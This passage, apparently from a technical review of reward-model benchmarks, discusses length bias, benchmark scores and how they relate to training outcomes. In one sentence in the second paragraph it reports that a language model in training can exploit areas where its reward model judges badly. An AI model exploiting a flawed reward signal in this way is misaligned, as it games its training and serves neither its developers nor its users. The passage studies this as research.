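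Length is one likely source of conflict. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, includes a simple baseline that apparently just favours longer answers. It matched 59.8% of users' votes on hard prompts, while Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model matched 56.6%. Because the chosen answer in Chat Hard is usually the shorter one, a reward model that had learned to discount length would score higher there and match fewer votes in the Arena, whether or not it had become better at checking answers against requests.

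Weaknesses elsewhere can also cancel out a gain. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the outcome of training better than its average did. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model judges badly. If so, a high score in one section would do little to prevent this, and the loss of factual accuracy with Skywork's data could matter more than the gain on off-topic answers.

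Wu and colleagues' models from reWordBench are a small example of a lower Chat Hard score going with better results in use. The model trained with the penalty scored 66.4% on the original Chat Hard, four points below the standard model. But when each model picked the best of 64 answers, or its picks were used as training data, a Llama 3 70B judge preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. When only answers of nearly equal length were compared, the judge still preferred them in 52% to 58% of comparisons.

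Wen and colleagues had 15 judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions, and people then checked how many constraints the selected answers satisfied. The judges' scores on IF-RewardBench predicted these results better than their scores on older instruction-following benchmarks did. Because the experiment measured instruction-following directly, rather than users' votes or mathematics, an unsuitable measure of success is a less likely explanation for the older benchmarks' weaker correlations. The correlations may be weaker because those benchmarks cover few kinds of instruction.
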